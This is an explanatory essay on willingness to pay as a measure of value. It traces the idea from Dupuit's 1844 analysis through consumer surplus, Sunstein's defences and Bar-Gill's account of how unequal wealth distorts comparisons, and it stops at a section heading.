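# Willingness to Pay as a Measure of Value

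## What is willingness to pay, and what is it meant to measure?

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to obtain a good or to avoid a harm. Economists use it to express benefits in money, including the benefits of things that are not bought and sold, such as clean air or a quiet street. Governments use it in cost-benefit analysis, which means judging a policy by adding up its gains and losses in money. In its guidelines for economic analysis, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) calls it the preferred measure of the benefits of environmental policy.

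The idea of willingness to pay can be dated fairly exactly to 1844, when the French engineer Jules Dupuit published *On the measurement of the utility of public works*. French law at the time prescribed the formalities for declaring a road or a canal to be of public utility, but Dupuit complained that nobody had a sound way to find out whether such a work was useful. He proposed to measure usefulness by "the maximum sacrifice which each consumer would be willing to make" to get a thing, expressed in money. Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from his article or from later attempts to correct it.

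Suppose a woman in a downpour would pay $12 for an umbrella and not a cent more. At a price of $8 she buys it, and at $15 she walks on and gets wet. At exactly $12 she is indifferent: having the umbrella and $12 less ranks level, for her, with having no umbrella and all her money. In symbols, let u stand for her ranking of situations and m for the money she has. Her willingness to pay, WTP, is the amount that makes this equation true:

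u(m − WTP, umbrella) = u(m, no umbrella)

The shop's price appears nowhere in it, and neither does the cost of making umbrellas.

### Price, cost and ability to pay

Dupuit was arguing against the economist Jean-Baptiste Say, who had taught that the price of a thing measures its utility. Some engineers had applied Say's rule to the roads of France. They put the roads' utility at 500 million francs because society paid that much each year for transport on them. Dupuit pointed out that if better roads or carriages halved the cost of transport, the engineers would have to conclude that the roads had become half as useful. Yet users would get the same services as before and have 250 million francs left over. The original payment showed only that the roads were worth at least 500 million to the people who used them. Dupuit compared the engineers to a man who cannot reach the top of a wall in the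 dark and announces that it is two metres high, when it may be fifty.

Cost is also different from willingness to pay, though respected writers had confused the two. In the chapter "Of the Natural and Market Price of Commodities" in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith held that a commodity sells "precisely for what it is worth" when its price just covers the rent, wages and profit needed to bring it to market. For Dupuit, a producer who puts 1,000 francs of work into an article and can find a buyer only at 100 has lost 900 francs of utility, because the work adds nothing to what the buyer would pay.

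Confusing the two can lead to a bad public decision, and Dupuit invented a case to show how large the error can be. A town buys 10,000 tons of building stone a year at 20 francs a ton. A new canal gives it access to an easier quarry a hundred leagues away, the price falls to 15 francs, and the town now buys 30,000 tons. The engineer Navier had valued canals by the carriage costs they saved compared with a road. By that method, this canal's benefit is 87 francs a ton, or 2,610,000 francs a year. But nobody in the town would have paid to haul stone a hundred leagues by road. The buyers of the first 10,000 tons gain 5 francs a ton. The buyers of the other 20,000 tons had refused the stone at 20 francs, so they gain less, an average of 2.30 francs a ton on Dupuit's supposed figures. The whole benefit is 96,000 francs a year, about a twenty-seventh of the figure from Navier's method.

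Ability to pay is the easiest of these to confuse with willingness, because it limits how much a person can be willing to pay. A millionaire who dislikes opera can afford any seat in the house but may be willing to pay nothing. Smith described the opposite case, a very poor man who might like to have a coach and six horses but whose wish has no effect on the market because he cannot back it with money. The amount a person would pay therefore depends on both how much they want something and how much money they have, which is a problem when comparing a rich person's amount with a poor person's.

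### Consumer surplus

If price is only a lower limit on what a buyer would pay, finding the upper limit takes more information. Dupuit's method was to watch what people buy as the price changes. He imagined a town on high ground where water is hard to get and households buy yearly subscriptions, each supplying one hectolitre (100 litres) a day. At 50 francs per subscription, a household takes a single hectolitre a day and uses it sparingly. As pumps bring the price down in steps, the household finds less and less urgent uses for water.

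| Yearly price per hectolitre (francs) | Hectolitres taken | Newly added | What the added water is for | Least the added water is worth (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | Personal needs | 50 |
| 30 | 2 | 1 | Less urgent needs | 30 |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | Scrubbing the house daily | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | Watering the garden | 60 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | Keeping up the pond | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 | Running a fountain | 80 |

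The household refused a second hectolitre at 50 francs but bought it at 30, so that hectolitre is worth between 30 and 50 francs to it. The same reasoning applies to every later row. At 1 franc per hectolitre, the household buys 100 hectolitres for 100 francs. The lowest values consistent with its choices add up to 310 francs, so the water is worth at least 210 francs more to the household than it pays. The difference could be much larger. The highest values for the last 99 hectolitres add up to 730 francs, and the value of the first has no upper limit because the example never tries a price above 50 francs.

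Economists define consumer surplus as what buyers would have paid for a good minus what they did pay. Dupuit called the whole 310 francs or more "absolute utility" and the part left after payment "relative utility." The English economist Alfred Marshall later reached the same idea, apparently without knowing of Dupuit, and named it. He wrote in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that the price a buyer pays "can never exceed, and seldom comes up to" what he would pay rather than go without. R. H. Coase retells Marshall's illustration in the encyclopedia article *Consumer's Surplus*. A man would buy one pound of tea a year at 20 shillings and a second only if the price fell to 14. At 14 shillings a pound, he pays 28 for two pounds that are worth 34 to him, so his surplus is 6 shillings.

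The method also works where the price is zero, which is one reason it suits public works. Dupuit supposed a footbridge that people cross 2,080,000 times a year for free. If a toll were introduced and raised one centime at a time until nobody crossed, the toll at which each crossing stopped would show roughly what it was worth to the person making it. Adding up these values for all the crossings gives 102,000 francs a year on his figures. If the owner charges five centimes, the toll brings in 38,500 francs, the people who still cross keep a surplus of 27,500 francs, and 36,000 francs of benefit are lost because the others stop crossing.

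Adding up these amounts ignores how paying for the first units reduces the money left for later ones. A household that had really paid 50 francs for its first hectolitre and 30 for its second might then refuse some of the water for the fountain. Marshall avoided this problem by considering only goods that take up a small part of a person's spending. In the theory appendix to its guidelines, EPA (2024) says more formally that surplus calculated from ordinary purchases measures a gain in welfare (how well a person's life goes for that person) only if an extra unit of money is always worth the same to the buyer, which is "almost never true in reality". The 310 francs is therefore a safe minimum only for a household whose water bill is small relative to its income.

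### Compensation, acceptance and two kinds of evidence

The British economist John Hicks dealt with this problem by asking, instead of adding up purchases, what change in a person's money would cancel the effect of some other change on their welfare. Economists call this amount the compensating variation. If bus fares fall, and a passenger would be exactly as well off as before after handing back $90 a year, the compensating variation of the fare cut is $90 a year. That is also the most she would pay for the cut, so for an improvement, the compensating variation equals willingness to pay.

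Willingness to accept is the least money a person would take to give up a good or to bear a harm. A man who would put up with his neighbour's all-night party for $50, but not for $49, has a willingness to accept of $50. The measure also applies to doing without an improvement. As EPA explains, willingness to pay for cleaner air takes life without the cleaner air as the baseline, and willingness to accept takes life with it. The agency uses "willingness to pay" for both, to simplify its presentation and because that measure fits its test for policies, which is whether the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off. It expects the two amounts to be close when they are small relative to a household's wealth and the good has substitutes, although for some goods they differ widely. Dupuit also used both measures without distinguishing them. He defined utility by the sacrifice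 a buyer would make to acquire a thing, then illustrated it a few lines later with a consumer who says, "It would take 30 francs to make me give it up."

Economists infer willingness to pay from two kinds of evidence. A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what a person chooses. If a driver pays a $6 toll to save twenty minutes when she could have taken a free road, an observer can infer that the time saved is worth at least $6 to her. A stated preference is a ranking or an amount that a person reports in a survey, such as a householder's answer that he would pay $25 a year in extra tax to protect a marsh he will never visit. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on the Use of Stated Preference Methods* describes such survey questions as hypothetical and notes that federal agencies use them widely for goods that are hard to study through actual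 choices.

Dupuit's rising tolls are, at least in principle, a revealed preference method. He admitted that nobody had a full schedule, for any commodity, of what people would buy at each price, and he thought nobody ever would, because it depends on "the volatile will of human beings". He was content to put bounds on utility. If a canal costs more than the greatest utility it could have, the state can reject it without knowing its exact utility.

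### Value in use and value in exchange

Dupuit's quarrel with Say rested on an older distinction, which Smith drew in the chapter *Of the Origin and Use of Money*, between two meanings of "value". Value in use is the usefulness of an object, and value in exchange is its power to purchase other goods. The two can differ greatly. Nothing is more useful than water, yet it will buy almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use and will buy a great deal.

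Dupuit explained this with the example of a besieged city, which Ekelund and Hébert (1985) recount in *Consumer surplus* from one of his later articles. A city with a stream running through it has so much water that nobody will give anything for another litre. Once an enemy has cut off most of the supply, no inhabitant would trade a litre even for a diamond. The water is as good for drinking as before, but people would now use an extra litre differently. Price follows marginal willingness to pay, the amount a buyer would give for one more unit, whereas the benefit of having any water at all corresponds to total willingness to pay, the sum over every unit. In Dupuit's hill town, the one-franc price matches the least valuable part of the fountain, and the 310 francs include the drinking water.

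Dupuit's "utility" was not quite the same as Smith's value in use, though Dupuit thought it was. Smith seems to have judged usefulness from the outside, by what an object is good for, so he could call a diamond nearly useless while knowing what people paid for one. Dupuit left that judgement to the buyer, so a diamond for which someone would give 10,000 francs has 10,000 francs of utility, whatever it is for. Say had already taken this step with his example of a court cloak, a useless and uncomfortable garment that still counts as having utility if people will pay for it.

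### Three claims about one number

That transfer is compatible with at least three different claims about what a person's willingness to pay represents. People who argue about the measure often defend one of these claims and attack another.

The most modest interpretation is that willingness to pay records a trade-off the person would make. Suppose a man would give up to $200 for a bottle of tonic that he believes will cure his arthritis. Whether he would is a matter of fact that one could test by offering him the bottle at $190. The amount depends on his circumstances, however. Louis Bordas, an engineer who attacked Dupuit's article in 1847, asked how anybody could state what he would sacrifice for a kilogram of meat when the answer varies with his means and with the price of other foods. Ekelund and Hébert report that Bordas doubted any theory could rest on something so variable. That seems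 too strong, since a pulse also varies with circumstances and doctors still measure it. But he was right that the number means little unless we know the person's income and the other prices. EPA observes that using dollars as the unit is convenient for comparing benefits with costs but has "no theoretical significance".

A second, larger claim is that willingness to pay indicates the person's welfare. If the tonic is coloured water, the man would still make a real trade-off by paying $200 for it, but he would be worse off. Unlike the trade-off claim, the welfare claim therefore assumes that people rank their options by how good those options are for them and know enough to rank them correctly. The agency infers welfare indirectly. It treats utility as subjective and unobservable, and assumes that consumers can rank bundles of goods but can't rate how much better one is than another. It then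 uses a consumer's choices to compute a sum of money that represents the difference between two situations for that person. Comparing this sum with someone else's requires a further assumption about what money is worth to each of them, and Dupuit knew that assumption could fail. He found it hard to decide who was hungrier, a rich man who would give a million for a kilogram of bread or a poor man who had nothing to offer and would risk his life for it.

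The most ambitious claim is that willingness to pay measures what a thing is worth. Imagine someone who would pay nothing for an old manuscript and would in fact get nothing out of owning it. Zero is then the correct measure of both his trade-off and his welfare, but it seems a historian could still reply that the manuscript is valuable and that he fails to see it. Ruling out that reply requires holding that a thing's worth is nothing more than what people would give for it. Dupuit at times wrote as though he held this view, as when he claimed that "the only real utility is that which people are willing to pay for." Elsewhere in the same article, he granted that his measure was not a rigorous one of the power of things to satisfy human needs, and explained that political economy used it because political economy deals only with wealth.

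### Two senses of "objective"

Defenders of willingness to pay often call it objective, and critics often deny this. They may not be disagreeing, because "objective" has two senses here.

Willingness to pay has a good claim to being objective in the sense that the analyst records it without adding his own opinion. EPA bases its method on what it calls consumer sovereignty, the principle that the values in an analysis should reflect the preferences of the people affected, not those of the analyst or the policy maker. An official who thinks fountains are frivolous must still record the household's 80 francs. The household's attitude is subjective, but the official's record of it can be accurate or inaccurate, as an opinion poll can.

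In the other sense, a value is objective if it holds regardless of what anyone wants. Bordas thought of utility this way, insisting that the utility of tea "is inherent to this substance" and does not depend on its price. Carl Menger, one of the founders of modern value theory in the 1870s, disagreed. Econlib's *Carl Menger on Value* reproduces a passage in which he calls value a judgement people make about the importance of goods for their lives and well-being, and adds that it "does not exist outside the consciousness of men". On Menger's view, willingness to pay can be a faithful record of value, but not of anything objective in Bordas's sense. Someone who agrees with Bordas could accept every figure in a survey and still think the respondents are wrong about the thing's value.

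The first kind of objectivity applies only to the recorded amounts. To turn those amounts into a measure of satisfaction, an economist has to make assumptions, such as that money is worth the same to the buyer throughout. This seems to be what Ekelund and Hébert have in mind when they conclude that the theory of consumer satisfaction can never become entirely "scientific" or objective, though they add that economics makes little sense without the theory.

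## Why do economists and governments rely on it?

Most defenders of willingness to pay (WTP) do not think that a thing's worth is just what people would give for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has written about the measure for almost two decades, mostly in its favour, finds "no plausible argument that WTP is important in itself" in *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare* (2007). He thinks policymakers should attend to it because of its connection to welfare. Defenders therefore have to explain why an official who cares about people's lives should consider how much they would pay. They give five main reasons, which rest on different assumptions.

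### Welfare and autonomy

The most common reason is that people usually know better than anyone else what a purchase will do for them. Sunstein imagines two people considering buying a television. Jones is rich, already owns a good set and would pay up to $1,000 for a new one. Smith is poor, has no set and would pay up to $75. Smith would enjoy a television far more than Jones would, so the figures are a bad guide to who would gain more. But each person would be better off keeping the money if the price were above their own figure. Making Smith pay $100 would leave Smith worse off, and an official would need to know a great deal about Smith's life to set a better limit than Smith's own.

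Willingness to pay matters for policy because a regulation can amount to a compulsory purchase. In *The value of a statistical life*, Sunstein (2013) supposes that everyone would pay at most $60 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death from drinking water. A regulation that removes the risk but adds $100 to each water bill makes everyone pay $100 for something worth $60 to them. They might have preferred to spend the money on food, education, or removing a one-in-20,000 risk, which is five times as large.

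One objection is that some people would pay only $60 because they are poor, and would pay $120 if they had twice the wealth. Sunstein replies that they do not have twice the wealth, and that charging them as if they did makes them poorer. If their poverty is unjust, the remedy is to give them more money. This seems to be a sound argument against charging poor people more than they would pay, but it does not settle whether somebody else should pay to protect them, which Sunstein treats as a separate and harder question.

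The argument from autonomy holds that people should be in charge of their own lives, so how they divide up a limited income is their decision, even if they are poor judges of their own welfare. An official who overrides that decision insults them, even if they later like the result. Sunstein applies this argument only to informed choices. The man who would pay $200 for an arthritis tonic without knowing it is useless is not exercising much control over his life.

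Autonomy is a better reason for leaving people alone than for adding up what they would pay. In a cost-benefit analysis, the large sum one person would pay can outweigh another person's refusal, and it is hard to see how that respects the second person's judgement.

### What else the money could do

Willingness to pay shows how much people value something compared with the other things they could buy. Suppose a council has to choose between a swimming pool, a bigger library and later buses because it can afford only one. If it asks residents whether they want each project, most say yes to all three, which doesn't help it choose. Asking how much they would pay is more useful. A resident who would pay $80 a year for the buses and $15 for the pool has shown which she prefers and how much other spending she would give up for each.

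One argument for measuring value by willingness to pay rests on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, tells officials to value goods and services at their opportunity cost. If a council opens a pool, the builders and lifeguards it hires could have produced something else that people would have paid for. Measuring the pool's benefits by what people would pay for them therefore puts the benefits in the same terms as the costs.

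The argument only shows that people should have to give something up when they say what they want. The council could instead ask how many bus routes residents would trade for a pool. Money is convenient because people can exchange it for almost anything and the costs are already measured in it.

### A measure that officials can use

Nobody can observe welfare directly, but what people spend is evidence of it. HM Treasury tells officials to start from market prices. If there is no usable price, they should look at behaviour, such as how much more people pay for houses near parks, or what visitors spend in time and travel to reach a free site. The Treasury allows surveys of willingness to pay only if there is no robust evidence from behaviour. The Department for Transport's standard value for travel time reflects what people would pay for a shorter journey, or the compensation they would need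 for a longer one.

*Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Adler and Posner, 1999) gives the most developed version of the practical argument. Adler and Posner accept critics' claim that cost-benefit analysis sometimes recommends morally unjustified outcomes. They do not think this alone is a reason to reject it, because it is a decision procedure and not a moral standard. A moral standard defines what makes an outcome good, while a decision procedure is a method for reaching good outcomes. For example, a speed limit is a decision procedure. Some drivers would be safe above it, but the police can enforce a number much more easily than an instruction to drive safely.

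On this view, the best procedure is the one for which the harm from bad decisions plus the expense of carrying it out is lowest. Adler and Posner argue that this total will usually be lower for cost-benefit analysis than for alternatives such as asking officials to compare people's welfare directly. They also think cost-benefit analysis restrains agencies that might otherwise evaluate projects improperly. But they argue that agencies should modify or abandon it if a project affects people of very unequal wealth, or people who are poorly informed about its consequences.

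The sceptics Sinden, Kysar and Driesen asked in *Cost-benefit analysis* how anyone knows that this proxy for welfare is accurate enough in practice. Adler and Posner (2009) replied in *New foundations of cost–benefit analysis* that no reasonable procedure could meet some of the critics' demands, and that feasibility analysis, which the critics prefer, has little to recommend it. It is fair to insist on a comparison with rivals, but we can't tell which procedure makes fewer mistakes without some independent evidence about welfare to help us recognise a mistake. The practical argument therefore needs either the assumption that people choose what is good for them or some other evidence, such as health records or reports of life satisfaction.

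Governments use other methods where willingness to pay is awkward to apply. British officials value greenhouse gas emissions by what it would cost to meet the country's reduction targets. They typically choose between defence projects by cost-effectiveness, because defence's contribution to peace and security is hard to express in money.

### Sugden's argument from opportunity

The economist Robert Sugden defends a role for willingness to pay without claiming that it measures welfare. The welfare argument assumes that people have settled preferences, which their payments reveal. In *Consumers' surplus when individuals lack integrated preferences* (2015), Sugden doubts this because experiments suggest that a person's preferences can shift from moment to moment or with how the choice is presented. If so, a payment cannot show how well an outcome satisfies a person's stable preferences, because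 she may not have any.

Sugden's alternative is the opportunity criterion, which he introduced in *The opportunity criterion* (2004). A person's opportunity set contains everything she could obtain through her own choices. Enlarging that set counts as an improvement for her, whatever she turns out to want. An economy meets the criterion if people can make any feasible transaction they might want to make. Each person can then get whatever she wants, when she wants it, if she is willing at that time to pay enough to persuade others to supply it. The only assumption about preferences is that, at any given moment, people prefer more money to less.

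Sugden values opportunities without asking whether people will use them well, because he is addressing private individuals who might make agreements with one another rather than advising a benevolent planner. He asks whether each individual would see the criterion as serving her own interests. He also treats a person as responsible for her choices over time, even if they are inconsistent. For example, a woman who would buy a coat on Monday but not on Tuesday can still be glad to have had the chance on both days.

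Sugden applies this to Dupuit's footbridge, where the crossings are worth 102,000 francs a year but a five-centime toll raises only 38,500. If the bridge costs 80,000 francs a year, an entrepreneur limited to that toll would not build it. If he could charge users different amounts, he might cover his costs without turning anyone away, and the users would still keep 22,000 francs of benefit between them. Under Sugden's ideal, entrepreneurs would build a bridge if and only if such tolls could pay for it, collect only what it costs, and deter nobody willing to pay the extra cost of their crossing. He proposes this as an aim for regulation and does not expect an unregulated market to achieve it.

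Sugden also corrects Dupuit on a technical point. The most that such tolls could raise does not always equal the value an economist calculates from how demand changes as a single price rises, so the 102,000 francs is only an approximation here.

The argument is strongest for projects that could cover their costs through voluntary transactions. A tax-funded bridge gives its users more opportunities but leaves other taxpayers with fewer. Sugden's principle that more opportunity is better provides no way to decide whose opportunities should come first.

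### Paretoville

In a 2007 article, Sunstein imagines a city, Paretoville, where the case for willingness to pay is meant to be strongest. Everyone there has the same income and wealth. Some citizens are deciding whether to buy a computer, an insurance policy, an investment or a small reduction in their risk of death. They have enough information to decide, would pay only up to a certain amount, and will bear the cost themselves. Sunstein asks why officials should make them pay more than they choose to.

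It is hard to think of a good answer, though equal wealth matters less here than the description suggests. A citizen who has to pay $100 for something worth $60 to her is worse off whether her neighbours are rich or poor. This still holds when Sunstein adds inequality to the city. The most important condition is that the people who benefit also pay. Each citizen's gain can then be compared with her own loss, so nobody has to decide whether one citizen's gain is bigger than another's loss.

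The water example from 2013 also assumes that everyone would pay the same $60. Suppose instead that three households share a well. They would pay $30, $60 and $200 to have it cleaned, and cleaning it costs each of them $80. Together they would pay $290 for a job that costs $240, so the project passes a cost-benefit test. But two of the three households have to pay more than they think it is worth, so the objection to forced purchases now counts against it. Anyone defending the project has to say that the third household's gain of $120 outweighs the others' losses of $50 and $20. Equal wealth matters here because it gives some reason to think that a dollar means about as much to one household as to another.

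In *Wasting Away in Paretoville*, a reply to Sunstein, Heinzerling and Ackerman (2007) call the city of Paretoville "a peripheral case at best". They complain that its citizens have impossibly good information, that their purchases never affect anyone else, and that the city has no public goods, meaning things a community has to decide on collectively. In their example, John would like to "buy" one Iraq war and Cindy none, and no purchase can satisfy both. They also ask why the question is always what the victims of pollution would pay to stop it, and never what the polluters would pay to continue.

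The reply is unfair to Sunstein in places. Heinzerling and Ackerman describe the citizens as asocial people who want only to accumulate consumer goods, which he never says. But I think they are right about public goods. As with the shared well, when everyone has to have the same thing at the same charge, some people will probably pay more than they would choose to. The argument from Paretoville is therefore not enough to justify adding together the amounts people are willing to pay. Willingness to pay can still be useful for public goods. Dupuit devised his measure for roads and canals, and an analyst can include what the neighbours would pay to avoid the noise.

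How often the beneficiaries pay is partly a factual question, and the evidence in Sunstein's 2007 article is mixed. When American states introduced compensation for injured workers, the wages of non-union workers fell by almost exactly the expected value of the new benefits. Water companies pass the cost of safety rules on to their customers. Disabled workers, however, do not pay for the adjustments the law requires employers to make. In California, buyers of new cars paid between $1,000 and $2,000 for equipment to reduce pollution, while the air improved most in the poorest neighbourhoods. Wealthier areas had 25% less nitrogen dioxide than poorer ones in 1980, but by 1998 the difference had almost disappeared.

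Sunstein gives a hypothetical example of what can go wrong in cases like these. A regulation would remove a risk from people's water at a cost of $50 a person. People would pay $20 each to remove the risk, so the regulation fails a cost-benefit test by $30 a person. But they pay only $5 of the cost, and the other $45 comes from the water companies' profits or their employees' wages. Whether the regulation reduces welfare depends on how much the $45 matters to the people who lose it, which the $20 figure doesn't measure.

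### Sunstein's later position

The 2007 article set autonomy aside to concentrate on welfare, but Sunstein (2025), in *WTP*, gives two reasons for using the measure, that it respects autonomy and that it can capture effects on welfare. In the monograph *Willingness To Pay* (2025), he concedes that the measure is an imperfect proxy for welfare, especially for goods that people have no experience of buying, but defends it as the best proxy available and the easiest to administer. He also accepts that analysts may need to adjust the figures when people would pay little because they have little money.

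In *Two Cheers for Willingness to Pay*, Sunstein (2026) calls the use of the measure "a precious human achievement" and gives it two cheers, "possibly two-and-a-half". His reservations are about missing information and biased judgement. He also mentions philosophical objections, such as that people deprived of something may have learned not to want it.

A few months later, Sunstein (2026) went further in *Miswanting*. He wrote that if a government can be confident that people will not pay for things that would greatly benefit them, perhaps it should abandon willingness to pay and look directly at what would improve their lives. This follows easily if willingness to pay is only a proxy for welfare, but it is harder to reconcile with the argument from autonomy, at least for people who understand the choice and still decline to pay.

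### The conditions for the case

The full case for using willingness to pay to judge which policies benefit people most seems to need four conditions. One is that the people who benefit also pay, since otherwise the amounts they would pay don't measure what the policy does to those who bear its cost. Another is that the people affected have similar wealth, which matters little when each person decides on her own purchase but a great deal when an analyst adds up different people's amounts.

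People's choices must also be informed and reasonably stable, though Sugden's argument does not require stability. Being informed is difficult when risks are small. Sunstein asked about thirty-five Harvard law students what they would pay each year to reduce a cancer risk from one in 500,000 to one in 600,000. He treated the median answer, $50, as the price of removing a risk of one in 100,000, but the reduction he described is only one in three million. If a specialist can misjudge such a figure by a factor of thirty, the students probably did not have a clear idea of what they were buying.

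Finally, the good's value has to lie in what it does for the buyer. Sunstein's Paretoville examples, such as a computer or an insurance policy, all meet this condition because they are useful to the person who pays for them. But John may support the war because he thinks it is just, not because it benefits him, and Cindy may think it is a crime. The amount each would pay shows how much they would sacrifice for that belief, but not whether getting their way would make them better off or which of them is right.

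## Does paying more mean benefiting more when incomes differ?

In Sunstein's example, Jones would pay $1,000 for a television and Smith only $75, although Smith would enjoy it far more. The usual explanation is that money does less for Jones, who is rich. Economists usually assume that the marginal utility of money, the welfare a person gains from one more unit of it, falls as wealth rises. An extra $500 might keep a poor family's heating on through the winter, while a millionaire might not notice it. Few people dispute this, but people disagree about how badly it distorts comparisons between people, and about whether officials should correct for it when they judge a policy or leave the correction to the tax system.

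### How wealth affects the amount

The law professor Oren Bar-Gill (2021), in *Willingness to Pay: A Welfarist Reassessment*, works out the size of the distortion with a simple model. Let w be a person's wealth, v(w) the utility she gets from that wealth, and Δu the benefit that a policy would bring her. Her willingness to pay, m, is the amount that solves this equation:

v(w) − v(w − m) = Δu

The left side is the utility she would lose by handing over m, and the right side is what she would gain.

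Bar-Gill treats utility as a quantity and assumes the same function v for everybody, so that people's gains can be compared. EPA assumes less, but without some assumption of this kind, nobody could say that Smith would enjoy the television more than Jones would.

A common choice for v is the logarithm, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. It means that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 does a person as much good as going from $200,000 to $400,000. Bar-Gill follows Richard Layard and colleagues, who used the logarithm as a first approximation in a study of reported happiness. (He multiplies it by one half, which changes the units of utility but not the comparisons between people.) With v = ln w, the equation becomes ln w − ln(w − m) = Δu, and solving it for m gives:

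m = w(1 − e^(−Δu))

The expression in brackets is the share of her wealth that the person would give up. This share depends only on the benefit, so the amount she would pay for a given benefit is proportional to her wealth.

Suppose a town can afford either a noise barrier beside Ruth's street or a clinic near Omar's home. Ruth has $200,000 and would gain 0.05 units of benefit from the barrier, about as much as she would from becoming 5% richer. Omar has $20,000 and would gain 0.10 units from the clinic. Ruth would pay 4.9% of her wealth, or about $9,750, and Omar would pay 9.5% of his, or about $1,900. Omar would benefit twice as much as Ruth, but a council that compared their bids would value the barrier about five times as highly as the clinic.

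### How large the error could be

Bar-Gill applies the model to American wealth, using figures from the Federal Reserve's 2016 survey of household finances. A person at the 70th percentile had about $280,000, which was 14.7 times the roughly $19,000 held by a person at the 30th. According to Bar-Gill, officials who relied on willingness to pay could choose a policy that helps the richer person over one that would help the poorer person 14 to 200 times as much. For people at the 60th and 40th percentiles, who had about $170,000 and $50,000, the range is 3.4 to 17 times.

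The ranges are wide because the error grows with the size of the benefit. When the benefit is small, the error is about as large as the wealth ratio. The higher figures come from a limit on what the poorer person can bid. Bar-Gill assumes that nobody would pay so much that they fell below subsistence, which he sets at 13.5% of median wealth, or about $13,500. Someone with $19,000 therefore can't bid more than about $5,500, however much the policy would help them. That person reaches the limit when the error is about 17. The figure of 200 is for a benefit twice the difference between having median wealth and having only enough to subsist. Few policies do that much for anyone, although saving someone's life presumably would.

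Even the figure of 14 is uncertain, because Bar-Gill's data cover what people own, and people also pay for things out of what they earn. A young doctor who owes more than she owns might still be willing to pay a lot for a quieter street. Incomes are less unequal than wealth, so the two people's spending power probably differs by less than 14.7 to 1.

The figure also depends on how quickly the marginal utility of money falls. Economists measure this with an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which marginal utility falls when wealth rises by 1%. For small benefits, the error equals the wealth ratio raised to the power of the elasticity. Logarithmic utility has an elasticity of 1, so the error is 14.7. Bar-Gill's appendix also uses a square-root function, which has an elasticity of 0.5 and reduces the error to 3.8. The British government uses an elasticity of 1.3, which would raise it to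 33. Bar-Gill does not defend any particular function, and aims only to show how to calculate the distortion once somebody has chosen one. All three elasticities imply that comparing bids favours the richer person, so the direction of the error is much less doubtful than its size.

### Who pays for the policy

How much harm the error does depends on who pays. Bar-Gill distinguishes four cases, based on whether the beneficiaries or other people pay for the policy, and whether the analysis uses the amounts the affected people would pay or one average for the whole population.

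| | Officials use the affected people's own figures | Officials use one average figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Other people pay**, for example through taxes | Favours the rich, even when the poor would benefit more | A better guide, if the benefit does everyone about the same good |
| **The beneficiaries pay**, for example through prices | A good guide to whether they would gain overall | Poor people pay too much, and rich people miss things they would have bought |

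Omar's bid for the clinic is low because he needs his money for rent and food. But if the town pays for the clinic out of general taxes, he will keep that money anyway, so an official who uses his bid is counting a sacrifice he won't have to make. The US Department of Transportation also uses figures that vary with income. Bar-Gill reports that the department's 2016 guidance puts a higher value on time saved for air and high-speed rail passengers than for bus passengers, explicitly because the air and rail passengers are richer and would pay more.

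Using the average willingness to pay for everyone removes this bias for benefits that everybody wants, such as a lower risk of death. Bar-Gill imagines one policy that would save 1,000 lives among the rich and another that would save 2,000 among the poor. If officials valued lives by each group's own willingness to pay, they might prefer to save the 1,000. If they used one figure for every life, as American agencies normally do, they would save the 2,000. Averaging helps little with benefits that only some people want, since the average bid for opera tickets would not show who enjoys opera.

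When the beneficiaries pay for themselves, basing decisions on average willingness to pay can hurt the poor. Suppose a regulator is considering requiring a safety device that would raise the price of a product and give Ruth and Omar the same benefit, 0.05 in utility. Ruth would pay about $9,750 for it and Omar about $975, so the average is about $5,360. If the device costs $4,000, it passes the test because the average exceeds the cost, and Omar has to pay $4,000 for something worth $975 to him. He loses 0.22 in utility from the payment and gains 0.05 from the device. If the device costs $7,000, it fails, and Ruth goes without something she would gladly have bought at that price.

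When Bar-Gill compares the 70th and 30th percentiles, the average willingness to pay for a small benefit is 7.85 times what the poorer person would pay. (He writes 6.85 times, but in his equation that number is only the excess over what the poorer person would pay.) In this case, officials should consider Omar's need for rent money, so they should use his own low figure. Bar-Gill calls it "a feature, not a bug" that officials would then adopt a policy for the rich and reject an equally beneficial one for the poor.

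Ruth still ends up with the safer product and Omar without it, so relying on a figure that is a good guide to each person's gain can still widen the gap between them. Bar-Gill adds that using individual figures could make them less reliable over time. If officials keep choosing tax-funded projects that make the rich richer, rich people's bids will rise further, and bids will be an even worse guide to benefit for the next decision. He presents this as a possibility within his model, not as something he has observed in any country.

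Under most policies, the people who benefit pay part of the cost. Parents may pay for some of a school improvement through fees and property taxes, and carmakers may not be able to pass on the whole cost of airbags to buyers. An official therefore has to estimate who will bear the cost before deciding which figure to use.

### Strong wishes and full purses

In practice, the council in the example would see only Ruth's and Omar's bids, not how much each of them would benefit. Equal bids can reflect very different benefits. If Omar and Ruth each offered $1,900 for something, he would expect a gain of 0.10 and she would expect less than a tenth of that.

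In *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation*, Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto (2026) study a monopolist who charges different prices to different groups of customers. They treat willingness to pay as reflecting both a buyer's taste for the good and what else she could do with the money, and they note that a low willingness to pay often indicates hardship. A regulator who groups customers to maximize total consumer surplus may put people who would pay a lot into groups with low prices, which can benefit wealthy buyers at the expense of poorer ones. If the regulator instead gives priority to people who would pay little, richer customers pay higher prices, but total consumer surplus may be smaller and the seller may make more profit.

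There is some evidence that the two aims conflict in practice. Augias and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Dubé and Misra (2023), in which personalised prices reduced total consumer surplus but could increase consumers' welfare on measures that penalise inequality. Whether this helps the poor depends on who the low bidders are. Augias and colleagues say that giving low bidders priority is appropriate when bids differ mainly because people have different amounts of money. A regulator who took every low bid as a sign of poverty would also give discounts to rich people who have little interest in the good.

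An official can compare two bids from the same person without this ambiguity. A resident who would pay $80 a year for later buses and $15 for a swimming pool has the same income in both cases, so if she knows what is good for her, the buses would benefit her more. Knowing incomes helps when the bids come from two people, but an official who knows that Omar is poorer than Ruth still needs an assumption about v to work out how much of the difference between their bids is due to the difference in their incomes.

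### Distributional weights

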